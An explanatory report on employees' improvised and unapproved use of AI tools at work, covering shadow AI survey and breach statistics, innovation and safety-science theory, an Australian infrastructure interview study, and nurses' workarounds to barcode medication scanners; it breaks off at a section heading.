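# Employee improvisation with AI tools as a source of unanticipated risk

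## Employee improvisation and why safety planning can miss it

Employees often find uses for a tool that nobody planned, and some bring tools to work that nobody approved. They did this long before AI, but AI chatbots allow more of it because a single text box accepts almost any task a person can describe. Much of this improvisation is harmless or useful, but some of it exposes confidential records or puts false statements into official files, and the people who planned for the tool's safety may never have considered those uses.

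In an invented case, a clerk in a council's housing office answers letters from tenants. The council has bought a chatbot and approved it only for drafting replies. One Monday, with 140 letters unread, the clerk pastes in the whole batch and asks which ones are urgent. The list comes back in seconds and looks sensible. By the end of the month she sorts every batch that way, and two colleagues have copied her. Then the chatbot ranks a short, polite letter about a smell of gas near the bottom of the list, and nobody opens it until Thursday.

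The sorting is an *improvised use*, a use of a tool that an employee devises on the job and that neither the maker nor the employer planned. If the office's rules tell clerks to read every letter on arrival and the backlog makes that impossible, the sorting is also a *workaround*, a departure from the prescribed procedure that lets a worker get the job done despite an obstacle. If the chatbot had listed a gas leak that no tenant had reported, that would have been a *hallucination*, false content that an AI model presents as fact. The council is the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an AI system to use, as distinct from the company, or "lab", that built it. If the clerk switched to software that also booked the repair crews, she would be using an *AI agent*, in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that a computer then carries out.

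### Shadow IT and shadow AI

The older term *shadow IT* covers part of this problem. It means hardware, software or services that employees use for work without the IT department's approval, such as a sales team's customer list in somebody's private online spreadsheet. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use a definition from earlier research that depends only on the lack of approval and doesn't mention motive. They describe the people who adopt such tools as rarely malicious. A department needs something sooner than central IT can provide it, and a consumer app takes a minute to get. But an organisation cannot secure or audit a system it does not know it has.

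*Shadow AI* is a form of shadow IT in which employees use an unapproved AI system, or use an approved one through a personal account. Surveys suggest that it is common. The term should not be applied to every surprising thing that employees do with AI, and three variants of the clerk's story show why.

If the council had approved no chatbot and the clerk had used a free one on her phone, she would have been using an unapproved tool, the plainest form of shadow AI. It would also be shadow AI if the council had approved the chatbot but she found the work login slow and signed in with her own account. The product would be the same, and she might well feel that she had permission, but the council's contract with the supplier would not cover her private account, and the council's administrators could not see what she pasted there. In the original story, she used the approved tool through her work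 account for a purpose that nobody had planned, which is not shadow AI. Neither a list of blocked websites nor a scan for unapproved software would have stopped her, because all the software she used was approved.

Employees can also use unapproved tools in ordinary ways. Someone who drafts emails with an unapproved chatbot is using it exactly as its maker advertises. Other cases are harder to classify. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water services. Among the dangers they list are AI features embedded in other software, which add abilities that nobody has assessed. If such a feature arrives in an update, the employer approved the program before it had that ability, and the employee who clicks the new button may not think of it as a decision.

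### Why users change what they adopt

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Everett Rogers (1983) recalls that until about the mid-1970s, researchers who studied how new ideas and tools spread assumed that people adopted them unchanged. When someone in a survey described changing an innovation, researchers treated the answer as noise. Once they began to look at what adopters did, they found that changes were common. In a national survey of American schools that had taken up new teaching programmes, 56 percent had put only selected parts into practice, and 20 percent of the adoptions involved large changes. Of 104 adoptions by mental health agencies in California, 55 altered the innovation.

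Rogers calls this *reinvention*, meaning the changes that users make to an innovation as they adopt it. He says it is more likely when the innovation is a general tool with many possible applications (his example is the computer), when users bring very different problems to it, and when they have little contact with anyone who knows it well. These conditions seem to fit chatbots. The clerk learned the chatbot by trying things while facing a backlog, with no one from the lab or the IT department present.

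The schools changed the programme itself, whereas the clerk used an unchanged chatbot for a new purpose. Rogers counts this as a type of reinvention called reinterpretation, a term borrowed from anthropology for using an innovation for purposes other than those its inventors or promoters had in mind. In *Re-invention in the innovation process*, Rice and Rogers (1980) had earlier classified reinvention by whether anyone intended the change and where it came from, using a flexible small-bus service called Dial-A-Ride as their case. Intention is more revealing here, because the clerk meant only to sort one batch of letters, yet within a month the housing office was letting a chatbot set its priorities without anyone having decided that it should.

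Rogers does not regard reinvention as a fault. He writes that agencies promoting an innovation tend to see reinvention as a distortion of their product, while adopters tend to be proud of their changes, sometimes excessively. In the schools, programmes that staff had reinvented were more likely to survive because they fitted local circumstances better. That result is a reason for employers to be cautious about trying to eliminate improvised use.

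Eric von Hippel, an innovation scholar at MIT, treats users as a main source of new products. *Democratizing Innovation* (von Hippel, 2005) defines users as people or firms that expect to benefit from using a product, and manufacturers as those that expect to benefit from selling it. Across the studies it reviews, between 10 and nearly 40 percent of users had developed or modified products, though about half of those studies were not designed to yield representative rates. *Users' Low-Cost Innovation Niches* (von Hippel, 2005), a chapter of the same book, reports a study of scientific instruments in which users had developed 82 percent of the 17 improvements that let an instrument do something new, but only 13 percent of the 24 that made it more convenient or reliable. These counts are small, but if the pattern carries over to AI, employees are most likely to come up with the uses that a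 lab has never thought of.

Von Hippel explains this by the "stickiness" of information about needs and settings. Stickiness is the extra cost of moving a piece of information to a particular place in a form that a particular person there can use. The clerk, for example, knows that tenants with the worst problems often write the shortest letters. She has never written that down, nobody at the lab would think to ask her, and she would have no reason to volunteer it.

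von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, measured how much goes missing in this way. They studied two new machines that a computer manufacturer had built for its own factories, one to inspect dots of solder paste on circuit boards and one to place components on them. Interviews turned up 27 problems that users had run into on the factory floor and that were serious enough to merit repair. Designers or users had known about five of them before the machines arrived, but the other 22 surprised both groups. The placing machine, for instance, failed on light yellow boards. The factory had always used some yellow boards, but the samples that it sent to the designers happened to be green, and the designers built a camera system that could read green ones.

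In five of the 22 surprises, the relevant fact existed in the factory but the designers did not know it, as with the yellow boards. In ten, the designers knew the fact but did not see its importance. For example, they knew that the factory used solder paste, but they tested with adhesive tape because solder would have brought hazardous-materials rules into the laboratory, so they never saw components slide off the mounds of paste. In the other seven, people created the relevant fact after the machine was in place, sometimes because operators improvised. Designers had assumed that anyone who needed to shift a component would type in new coordinates. Operators found this tedious, so they used an obscure command several menus down and then asked for a better version of it.

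Those designers and users worked for the same company, and the machines had narrow, well-specified jobs. An AI lab sells a general-purpose tool to organisations that its staff will mostly never visit. The lab can study usage records that machine builders in the 1990s lacked, which may partly make up for having less contact with users.

### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers reached a similar view by studying accidents and everyday operations. They distinguish *work as imagined* (how people assume work should go) from *work as done* (what happens in practice). *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (Hollnagel, 2017) traces the distinction to French ergonomics in the 1950s. The council's memo approving the chatbot for drafting replies is an example of work as imagined, while the Monday batch is work as done.

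Everyone who plans work has to imagine how it will go, including the person who will do it. People planning their own day quickly notice when the plan fails and adjust. Hollnagel says the serious difficulty arises when people plan others' work from a different place, at a different time and without current knowledge of the job. He argues that these planners have little chance of feedback and cannot in practice predict how the work will unfold. In his view, they do their best, but they have too little time and their information is incomplete, late and partly out of date.

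An older tradition, which Hollnagel associates with Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", treated the plan as correct and any departure from it as the problem to fix. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams use the two terms without assuming that either is right. Hollnagel wants managers to treat the difference between plan and practice as information about the job, while keeping the variation within acceptable limits. For the housing office, that would mean asking why a clerk needed an AI tool to decide what to read first.

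His article makes a conceptual argument and contains no measurements, so the counts from the circuit-board factories usefully supplement it. His argument also makes blame harder to assign. If nobody can fully predict work done elsewhere, a planner who missed one particular use has not necessarily planned badly. Showing bad planning requires further evidence, such as repeated omissions of the same kind.

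### What a threat model leaves out

A *threat model* is a written account of who or what could cause which harm, and how. Organisations use it to decide what to test and guard against. The method comes from security engineering. Planners start with what they want to protect, list the people or events that could damage it, and trace how each could do so. They then rank the results, usually by likelihood and severity, and assign a test or safeguard to those that rank high enough. No organisation can test everything, so a threat model helps it decide where to spend effort, but dangers the planners didn't list go untested.

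A threat model for the council's chatbot might list a hacker who wants tenants' records, a dishonest employee who would sell their addresses, and a careless employee who sends a draft to the wrong tenant. The lab's threat model would list other people, perhaps including a fraudster who wants convincing letters. Each entry combines an assumed user, an assumed use and a route to harm.

The clerk's sorting fits none of them. She is an authorised user with good intentions, so planners looking for attackers will overlook her. Ranking letters by urgency is not among the uses the council approved. The route to harm is a letter that nobody read. No data leaves the building and every draft reply may be faultless, so a check on the quality of the chatbot's replies would not catch the problem. Other improvised uses are closer to what the threat model covers. If she had pasted the letters into her private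 account, the harm would have been the familiar one of exposed personal data, and only the person and the route would have been unusual.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found the same mismatch in the rules for critical infrastructure. Those rules are written on the assumption that an operator can identify its systems and draw a boundary around them, that risky activity passes through approved channels where someone can observe it, and that each consequential decision has an identifiable owner. Informal AI use undermines all three assumptions. The researchers therefore wrote their own threat model, which starts from well-meaning insiders instead of outside attackers and malicious staff. The risks it covers include data leaving the organisation through an AI tool, unassessed features inside existing software, and the loss of records that an investigator would need. They saw no major incidents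 at the 27 operators, so their model describes exposure more than damage. It does show that threat modelling can cover well-meaning employees if someone thinks to include them.

AI labs publish *frontier safety frameworks*, which are policies for the most severe risks. These frameworks set out what each lab tests for and which safeguards each risk requires, and they are based on threat models.

### Three meanings of "unanticipated"

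After an accident, people often say that nobody saw it coming. This can mean at least three things, each of which points to a different failure.

A risk can be unanticipated because nobody foresaw the kind of harm, even if people use the tool as expected. Rogers retells a case from an anthropologist's fieldwork among the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal people in Australia, to whom missionaries gave steel axes. People cut wood with them, as the missionaries had expected. But only men had owned the old stone axes, and women and children had borrowed them under rules that expressed respect for elders. The missionaries did not understand what an axe meant to the Yir Yoront, and they gave steel axes to everyone. Elders then had to borrow from women and younger men, and by Rogers's account the tribe's relations of age and sex fell into confusion.

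It can also mean that people foresaw the kind of harm but not the use that led to it. The housing office knew that a missed gas leak could kill someone, which is why it had a rule about reading letters on arrival. It also knew that chatbots make mistakes, but it had never considered that someone might use one to decide which letters a person would see.

Safety planning can also fail when people foresee a use but nobody is responsible for acting on that foresight. Suppose the lab's documentation warned customers not to let the chatbot rank urgent cases unchecked, and a council officer raised the same worry in a meeting. The lab assumed its warning was enough, while the council assumed the product had been tested.

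Hindsight can blur these distinctions, because whether someone foresaw a harm depends on how broadly it is described. If the description is as broad as "chatbots make mistakes", almost every later accident counts as foreseen, and if it is as narrow as "a gas letter will come 131st on the list one Monday", none does. A sensible description is one that a planner could use to choose a safeguard, such as "staff may let the chatbot decide what they read first". It also matters who foresaw the harm. A lab may know of a use that the employer has never considered, and the clerks may know of one that neither the lab nor the employer has heard of. Information in a file should not be treated as foresight, because in ten cases the machine designers had the crucial fact and overlooked it.

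### Blind spot or division of labour

The central question is whether AI labs' threat models systematically miss the risks of improvised use or whether the labs deliberately leave those risks to others. Any lab will overlook some uses, for the reasons von Hippel and Hollnagel give. The gap would be systematic only if the same kind of omission recurred across labs and over time because of how they plan.

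One answer is that the labs focus on attackers and on what their models can do, and overlook office workers trying to clear a backlog. The other is that the labs know employees improvise but leave the matter to the employers deploying the models, who know their staff, records and procedures and can change the rules quickly.

If there is a blind spot, the labs' documents should not mention improvised use, and its harms should surprise the labs. If there is a division of labour, the documents should assign specific tasks to the deployer, and the deployer should have the information and means to do them. A lab could also foresee a use like the clerk's sorting and assign responsibility for it on paper to an employer who never takes it on.

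## How common unapproved AI use at work is

If improvised use is common, it is more urgent to decide whether the labs or the employers should plan for it. Estimates of unapproved AI use at work range from about a quarter of employees to more than 80 percent, mostly because people count different things. Few of the estimates distinguish using an unapproved tool from finding a new use for an approved one, such as the housing clerk's sorting.

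### What employees admit

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025). Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries answered its online questionnaire, of whom 32,352 had jobs. KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, paid for part of the work, but the university team ran the research independently.

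The researchers asked employees who use AI at work how often they had used it "in ways that contravene policies or guidelines". Forty-four percent had done so at least once, with 13 percent doing it only rarely and 31 percent sometimes or more often. Because 27 percent of employees never use AI at work, those who had broken the rules make up about 32 percent of all employees.

Most of the related questions produced higher figures. Among AI users, 48 percent had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool, and 56 percent had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Forty-seven percent had used it in ways that someone could consider inappropriate, while 63 percent had seen or heard of others doing so. The researchers raise the possibility that people under-report their own behaviour, even though the survey was anonymous, which may explain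 this gap. But several people can see or hear about the same colleague's behaviour, so some gap would appear even if everyone answered honestly.

Canale and Soulis cite a finding that 61 percent of AI users had avoided revealing their AI use at least once. Another figure in circulation, 57 percent, is a combined measure that also covers presenting AI-generated content as one's own. Both figures include people who did this rarely, so neither shows that most employees routinely hide their AI use.

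In the survey, policy-breaking and uploading sensitive material were most common among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI (67 percent), compared with 56 percent where a policy guided its use and 33 percent where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues conclude that bans may be ineffective. The figures are weak evidence for that, because a ban makes every use a violation, and some employers presumably imposed one after discovering a problem. Employees also can't report breaking a rule they don't know about, and only two in five said their employer had a policy or gave guidance on generative AI, while almost one in five did not know.

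The survey is nearly two years old, and its global averages give small countries roughly as much weight as large ones because each country supplied about 1,000 respondents. In emerging economies, 72 percent of employees used AI at work at least every few months, compared with 49 percent in advanced economies. The global figures may therefore not apply well to an employer's staff in Germany or Japan.

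An even more widely quoted number comes from a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn study of 31,000 people, which Canale and Soulis summarise. It found that 75 percent of knowledge workers used generative AI at work and that 78 percent of AI users brought their own tools. Microsoft sells an office assistant, Copilot, which competes with those tools, so it has an interest in persuading employers to buy an approved product. The 78 percent also doesn't measure rule-breaking, since an employee whose firm had no AI policy in 2024 could bring a chatbot to work without violating anything.

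### What security companies count

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Monitoring software avoids that problem but records only what happens on the devices and accounts it covers. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, combines records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. It covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025.

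Verizon classes 45 percent of employees as regular users of AI, "authorized or not", on their work devices, up from 15 percent a year earlier. It also found that 67 percent of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts, slightly fewer than the year before. If both percentages describe the same group of users, the share of employees who regularly used AI through a personal account on a work device still rose from little more than 10 percent to about 30 percent.

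Verdict, a business news site, confused the two percentages when it reported that the share of employees using shadow AI had jumped from 15 to 45 percent. Those figures also include employees who use company-approved assistants.

Verizon also analysed alerts from data loss prevention software, which flags sensitive material leaving a company's machines but misses what employees type into their private phones. Shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious insider action in that data, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Among 858,440 events in which data went to generative AI tools, source code was the most common type. Research and technical documents appeared in 3.2 percent of policy violations.

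IBM's annual study counts breached organisations instead of workers. The latest sample, described in IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), was 602 organisations that suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. IBM sells identity, encryption and security automation products, and Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out that the findings favour such products.

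The share of incidents involving shadow AI rose to 43 percent, from 20 percent the year before. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes this as a share of security incidents, whereas Canale and Soulis describe the earlier figure as one in five breached organisations. Either way, the figures can't be generalised to all employers, because every organisation in the sample had already had a breach. An incident that involved shadow AI was also not necessarily caused by it.

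The rise is hard to interpret. Ponemon surveys a new, non-random sample every year, so part of the change could come from who took part. Organisations may also have become better at noticing shadow AI, although only 29 percent ran regular audits for it. Emerging Europe notes that the researchers consider their sample biased towards organisations with mature security programmes, so it probably doesn't represent small firms with no security staff.

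The cost figures have similar problems. In the 2026 study, breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, about $400,000 more than the average for all breaches. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* had put the added cost at $670,000 for organisations with high levels of shadow AI, and consultants and vendors still repeat that number. The average breach involving shadow AI that year cost $4.63 million, less than $200,000 above the overall average that IBM's later figures imply. Ponemon extrapolates all of these costs from interviews, not from financial records. Large companies might well have both more shadow AI and more expensive breaches, in which case the unapproved tools would not explain the extra cost.

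### One firm of 1,000 people

Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees who behave like the respondents in these sources. On the Melbourne figures, 730 of them use AI at work at least occasionally. The number doing something unapproved depends on how "unapproved" is defined.

| What counts as unapproved use | Source of the rate | Employees out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an AI policy or guideline sometimes or more often | Gillespie and colleagues | about 230 |
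| Using AI regularly on a work device, through a private account | Verizon, two rates multiplied | about 300 |
| Ever having broken an AI policy or guideline | Gillespie and colleagues | about 320 |
| Ever having put company information into a public tool | Gillespie and colleagues | about 350 |
| Ever having used AI without knowing whether it was allowed | Gillespie and colleagues | about 410 |
| Using free public AI tools for work | Gillespie and colleagues | about 510 |
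| Bringing one's own AI tool, if all 1,000 are knowledge workers | Microsoft and LinkedIn, in Canale and Soulis | about 585 |
| One infrastructure manager's guess about colleagues | Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues | 800 to 900 |

The groups overlap, but none fully contains another. An accountant who rewords emails with a free chatbot, at a firm with no AI rules, is one of the 510 but has broken no policy. A colleague who pastes a confidential contract into the firm's own approved assistant, against instructions, is one of the 320 but has not used an unapproved tool. The housing clerk might place herself among the 320, the 410 or neither, depending on whether she remembers that the council approved the chatbot only for drafting.

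Much of the remaining spread comes from different denominators. The 78 percent in the Microsoft and LinkedIn study is a share of people who already use AI, which works out to about 58 percent of all knowledge workers. Time frames matter too, since asking whether people have "ever" used AI counts someone who tried a chatbot once two years ago. For the definition of shadow AI that includes personal accounts, Verizon's 300 is probably the closest match, but it misses private phones and occasional use of unapproved tools. A reasonable reading is that at least three in ten employees use shadow AI in this sense, and that the share was rising quickly through 2025.

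### Managers, high earners and administrators

The clerk in the housing office is a junior employee with too many letters to read, and that sort of pressure seems to play a part. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between strain at work and complacent use of AI, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the survey does not support the idea that it is mainly frontline staff who improvise.

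Managers were more likely than other employees to use AI at work and to trust it. High earners were the income group most likely to report inappropriate or complacent use, at 70 percent. This broad category also includes relying on output without checking it. High earners were also more likely than other income groups to break AI policies. These differences remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI, but they were modest, with income explaining about 3 percent of the variation in policy-breaking.

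Sixty-three percent of employees with some AI education reported inappropriate or complacent use, compared with 46 percent of those without. But the trained group was also more likely to question what the AI produced. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trained employees may have formed their habits before guidelines existed. They may also recognise a violation when they commit one.

If senior people improvise at least as much as their staff, the likely harms change, because a finance director has access to more sensitive files than a clerk and fewer people will question what the director does with them. Senior people also often write the AI policy or decide whether to enforce it. Several of the managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed said that executives' enthusiasm for AI had encouraged staff to experiment before any rules were ready. One admitted using an unapproved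 tool to prepare a technical report. Others described IT administrators, whose accounts let them install almost anything, adding AI tools without asking for approval.

### Inside 27 infrastructure operators

Those interviews show in more detail how unapproved use takes hold. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, spoke to 32 people at 27 organisations: ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. The researchers recruited executives, senior managers and heads of functions such as security or data through professional networks. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Three researchers coded the first six transcripts together to agree on a framework, then divided up the rest and met regularly to compare their interpretations.

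Only one of the 27 organisations reported no shadow AI. Its representative credited early and comprehensive blocking, which began soon after ChatGPT became popular. That may be right, but interviewees elsewhere pointed out that staff could get around blocking by switching to their own phones or photographing a screen, and some had decided against blocking for that reason. Blocking leaves an organisation unable to see such use, so a report of no shadow AI does not establish that there was none.

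All the other participants described shadow AI as common. People used it to draft reports and emails, to make sense of regulations, and sometimes to write code. This use usually began before there was an official alternative and continued after one arrived; one participant said "the inertia of that has continued". Many organisations had introduced Microsoft Copilot as a safer substitute, and participants thought it reduced the risk, but some employees still preferred public tools because the approved one lacked a function or was harder to get. Slow budgeting also contributed, because free chatbots need no budget, while some operators plan their spending in cycles of four or five years.

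The researchers used these accounts to build the threat model that starts from well-meaning insiders. Its central idea is an "assurance boundary", the systems, rules and controls that allow an organisation's data flows and decisions to be observed and audited. Shadow AI weakens security when it handles data or shapes decisions outside that boundary, and the model describes three ways this happens.

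Employees can take data out of their organisation by pasting it into a public chatbot. Participants reported uploads of engineering drawings, spreadsheets and drafts for regulators. At one organisation, staff breached privacy by uploading code that contained personal information. At another, monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Managers often judged these leaks by whether they included customer data, but the researchers object that for a power or water company, losing an engineering document may be more dangerous.

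Unapproved use can also involve software that the organisation has already approved. A supplier may switch on an AI feature in an update, or employees may use an approved tool for a purpose that nobody has assessed. Only this part of the evidence clearly covers improvised use of approved tools. One participant described staff using approved technology, with data they had permission to see, in ways that no one had reviewed. Another worried that an AI assistant could combine such data to reveal what a colleague earns. This could happen without any access rule failing, because the employee could already open every document that the assistant used.

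The remaining route requires technical skill. Developers and administrators can install a model on a local machine, connect outside AI services to internal data, or build a system that searches company documents and passes relevant extracts to a chatbot. At one organisation, management discovered such systems only when the people who built them wanted to share them. These home-made tools may keep no logs and may let users read documents that the original access controls would have blocked.

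The researchers call the combined effect "assurance erosion". An operator can appear to comply with its legal duties but be unable to show an investigator which data an AI tool processed or who relied on its answer.

The researchers found no major incident at any of the 27 organisations. Participants described the leaks they knew about as limited, and some called them benign. This is only partly reassuring, because even in a random sample, which this was not, finding no major incident among 27 operators would be statistically compatible with one operator in ten having had one. The researchers also worry about how managers interpret the lack of visible harm. Several managers cited it as a reason to tolerate informal use, so each month without an incident could make the next risky upload seem more normal.

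No one reported unapproved AI agents either. One participant said of how staff use AI, "It's just chat". That may be true of office workers but not of technical staff, since Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's count in which half of developers had installed software that connects AI tools to other systems.

Senior interviewees are well placed to explain policies, budgets and what the monitoring software detects, but they are less likely to know what a technician does on a private phone during a night shift. They also have some reason to play down incidents that happened under their management, although many spoke frankly. The researchers acknowledge that the accounts are self-reported and may under-represent front-line practices. They chose senior staff because they were studying how organisations govern AI, and they do not present the 27 operators as a statistical sample. Hospitals and banks,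 which they did not study, may differ.

### From use to harm

None of these sources can show how often unapproved use leads to harm, because that would require a count of both the uses and the harms that followed. The closest figure comes from the Melbourne survey, in which 56 percent of AI users said they had made mistakes at work because of AI. But the question also covered approved tools, and a mistake could be anything from a misspelt name to a wrong dose. In the same survey, 35 percent of employees at organisations that use AI said that AI tools had increased privacy and compliance risks and 19 percent said the tools had reduced them, but no one checked these impressions against events.

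Verizon's alerts record something more concrete, but they do not show that harm occurred. Verizon uses the word "breach" only for confirmed disclosure to an unauthorised party, which excludes potential exposure. A programmer who pastes source code into a chatbot has sent it outside the company, but the alert does not show whether anyone reads or misuses it.

IBM's study has the opposite limitation, because it covers only organisations that had already had a breach. Among the shadow AI incidents in its 2026 sample, 49 percent led to lost or compromised data, 42 percent disrupted operations and about one in five ended in a regulatory fine. Ponemon would also need to know how common shadow AI is at similar organisations that had no breach to learn whether it makes one more likely. The Australian interviews suggest that shadow AI is nearly universal, since 26 of 27 operators had it. None of them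 reported a major incident. If almost every employer has shadow AI, finding it at a breached organisation is little evidence that it caused the breach.

All of these counts would leave out some harms. If an employee uses a chatbot informally and keeps no record, an investigator may later find a bad decision without learning that AI contributed to it. The counts would also leave out the housing clerk's gas letter, because nothing she did would have set off an alert.

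## Nurses' workarounds for barcode medication scanners

Hospital researchers have observed behaviour much like the housing clerk's by shadowing nurses on a ward. The best-documented case from before generative AI involves the handheld scanners that nurses use to check medicines before giving them. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 types of workaround, none of them malicious.

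### What the scanner checks

Hospital staff catch far fewer of the mistakes made when a nurse gives a medicine than of those made at earlier stages such as prescribing, because hardly anyone checks after the medicine is given. Koppel and colleagues cite an Institute of Medicine estimate that the average hospital patient is subject to about one such error a day.

Suppose a patient is due 200 milligrams of a drug, which the pharmacy supplies as four 50-milligram tablets in separate packages. The nurse scans her own badge to log in, fetches the tablets and compares their labels with the patient's electronic medication record. She then scans the packages and the barcode on the patient's wristband. The software checks both against the order to confirm the right patient, drug, dose, route (such as by mouth or by injection) and time. If everything matches, she gives the tablets and records that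 she gave them. If something doesn't match, an alert sounds or appears on the screen, and she must either change what she is doing or override the alert and enter a reason.

The software compares barcodes and has no other information about the patient or the medication, so the check works only while each barcode stays attached to what it identifies.

### Fifteen workarounds at five hospitals

Between 2003 and 2006, Koppel and colleagues studied two widely used scanning systems at a 470-bed teaching hospital in the American Midwest and four hospitals on the East Coast. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses and interviewed 29, along with pharmacists and managers. They attended staff meetings about the scanners and took part in one hospital's formal hazard analysis. They also reviewed a month of computer logs from the East Coast hospitals, covering 307,698 doses.

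In seven of the 15 workarounds, staff skip a step, for example by giving a drug without scanning the patient. In one, they do steps out of order, recording a drug as given before the patient has swallowed it. In the other seven, they add or alter a step, for example by muting the alarm so that it doesn't wake anyone.

Staff overrode the system for 10.3 percent of doses and, in a separate count, for 4.2 percent of patient identity checks. These figures don't measure how often staff used workarounds, because a nurse may have a good reason to override an alert and many workarounds are not recorded as overrides. The logs contained evidence of only three of the 15 types of workaround.

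One workaround that did not appear in the logs was to scan a spare copy of a patient's wristband barcode instead of the wristband. Staff stuck copies on doorjambs, computer carts, clipboards and the scanner itself, or wore several on one sleeve. This let them complete the computer's checks away from the bedside. Suppose a nurse scans the barcode for the patient in room 12 from her sleeve, then scans the tablets ordered for that patient. The codes match, so there is no alert. If she then walks into room 14 by mistake, she gives the tablets to the wrong patient. Hospitals bought the scanners to prevent this error, but the record would show that the patient's identity was confirmed.

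In another workaround, a nurse who needs four packages for the 200-milligram dose scans one package four times, assuming that all four are identical. If one of the others holds a 100-milligram tablet, the patient gets 250 milligrams while the record shows 200. If it holds a different drug that looks similar, the patient gets something that no doctor ordered. The scanner cannot detect either mistake because the nurse never scanned that package.

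A third example comes from *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), a column by the consultancy Patient Safety Solutions. The first nurse the consultants watched using a new scanning system found a smudged label and copied the label from the hospital's ordering software. In effect, the system then compared the order with a copy of that order.

### Causes on the ward

Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes, many of which would have been hard to find in a vendor's laboratory. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and some brought medicines from home that had no barcode. Insulin was kept in a refrigerator far from the scanner. Some computer carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor and couldn't see warnings on the screen. On some packages, the barcode was covered by a label reminding nurses to scan it. When a patient needed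 a drug urgently, some nurses gave it without scanning, which may sometimes have been the safer choice.

Staff attributed 3,631 of the 6,035 patient overrides to a missing or unreadable wristband barcode and 1,334 to flat batteries or other equipment trouble. Their reasons for medicine overrides are less informative because in 24,620 of 31,772 cases they reported only that the barcode would not scan, not whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault.

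Eleven of the 31 causes concerned the technology itself, including screens that needed too many clicks and warning beeps that sounded like confirmation beeps. Some of these faults developed through use. After a few batteries had failed, staff left the devices charging continually, which made the batteries fail sooner. A designer who tested a fully charged scanner on a clean label in a quiet room would have found few of these problems, because the test would have reproduced the work as designers imagine it rather than as staff do it.

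Koppel and colleagues do not document what the designers considered beforehand. But by 2008, vendors knew about many of the workarounds, nurses often reported them, and hospital committees routinely discussed them. The workarounds were unanticipated mainly in that nobody had planned for them, and they persisted after people found out.

The hazard analysis at the Midwestern hospital suggests that the right people can foresee workarounds. A team of nurses, pharmacists, physicians, engineers and others mapped each step of giving a medicine and listed the ways it could fail. They found 202, of which 92 involved the scanners, and identified 13 of the 15 workarounds. Researchers learned about the two they missed from watching or talking to nurses. Some staff peeled the barcodes off packages to scan them all in one motion, and some took the scanner into a room while the cart displaying its alarms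 stayed outside.

Six members of that team were nurses who used the system, so they were partly reporting what they had already seen. The result therefore does not show that a team could have written the same list before the scanners arrived. Van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology and medication safety*, argues for trying, because hospitals often adjust such systems only after users report errors.

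### Whether workarounds led to errors

Koppel and colleagues did not measure errors or harm. Van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues measured errors in *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (2018), for which observers watched nurses give 5,793 doses at four Dutch hospitals. The odds of an error were about three times as high when the nurse used a workaround. The workaround may not have caused the error, though, because being rushed might lead a nurse both to use a workaround and to make an error. Omitted doses made up 78 percent of the errors, so the overall ratio may be a poor guide to the rarer cases in which a patient received the wrong drug or dose.

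In the same observations, 63 percent of doses involved at least one workaround, according to *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020). Staffing was the factor most strongly associated with workarounds. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer, while the nurse's experience made no significant difference. This pattern fits an explanation based on workload, as with a clerk facing 140 unread letters, better than one based on ignorance.

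Nurses sometimes left a medicine unscanned because it had no barcode. For *Barcode medication administration technology use in hospital practice*, Mulac, Mathiesen and colleagues (2021) watched 44 nurses on two wards of a Norwegian hospital. The nurses left 259 of 884 medicines unscanned, and about three-quarters of those (196) had no barcode. A manager who looked only at the scanning rate could have blamed the nurses for a problem that began when someone stocked the drawer. In the same study, scanning stopped nurses from giving the wrong medicine to 11 patients.

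Scanners probably reduce errors overall, despite the workarounds. *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (2010) compares units at an American teaching hospital before and after it introduced scanners with electronic records. Errors other than mistimed doses fell from 11.5 to 6.8 percent of doses, and potential drug-related harms from those errors fell from 3.1 to 1.6 percent, according to *The Oncology Pharmacist*.

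*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews that associate scanning with fewer errors in drug, dose, patient and route, but find little effect on timing. Results vary considerably between studies, and most of the research is American. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Scanning medication administration systems* (2021) also rates scanners as likely to reduce errors, but describes much of the evidence as weak. Many studies had no control group, and most of the hospitals were introducing electronic records at the same time, so scanners may not account for all of the improvement.

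### Attempts to reduce workarounds

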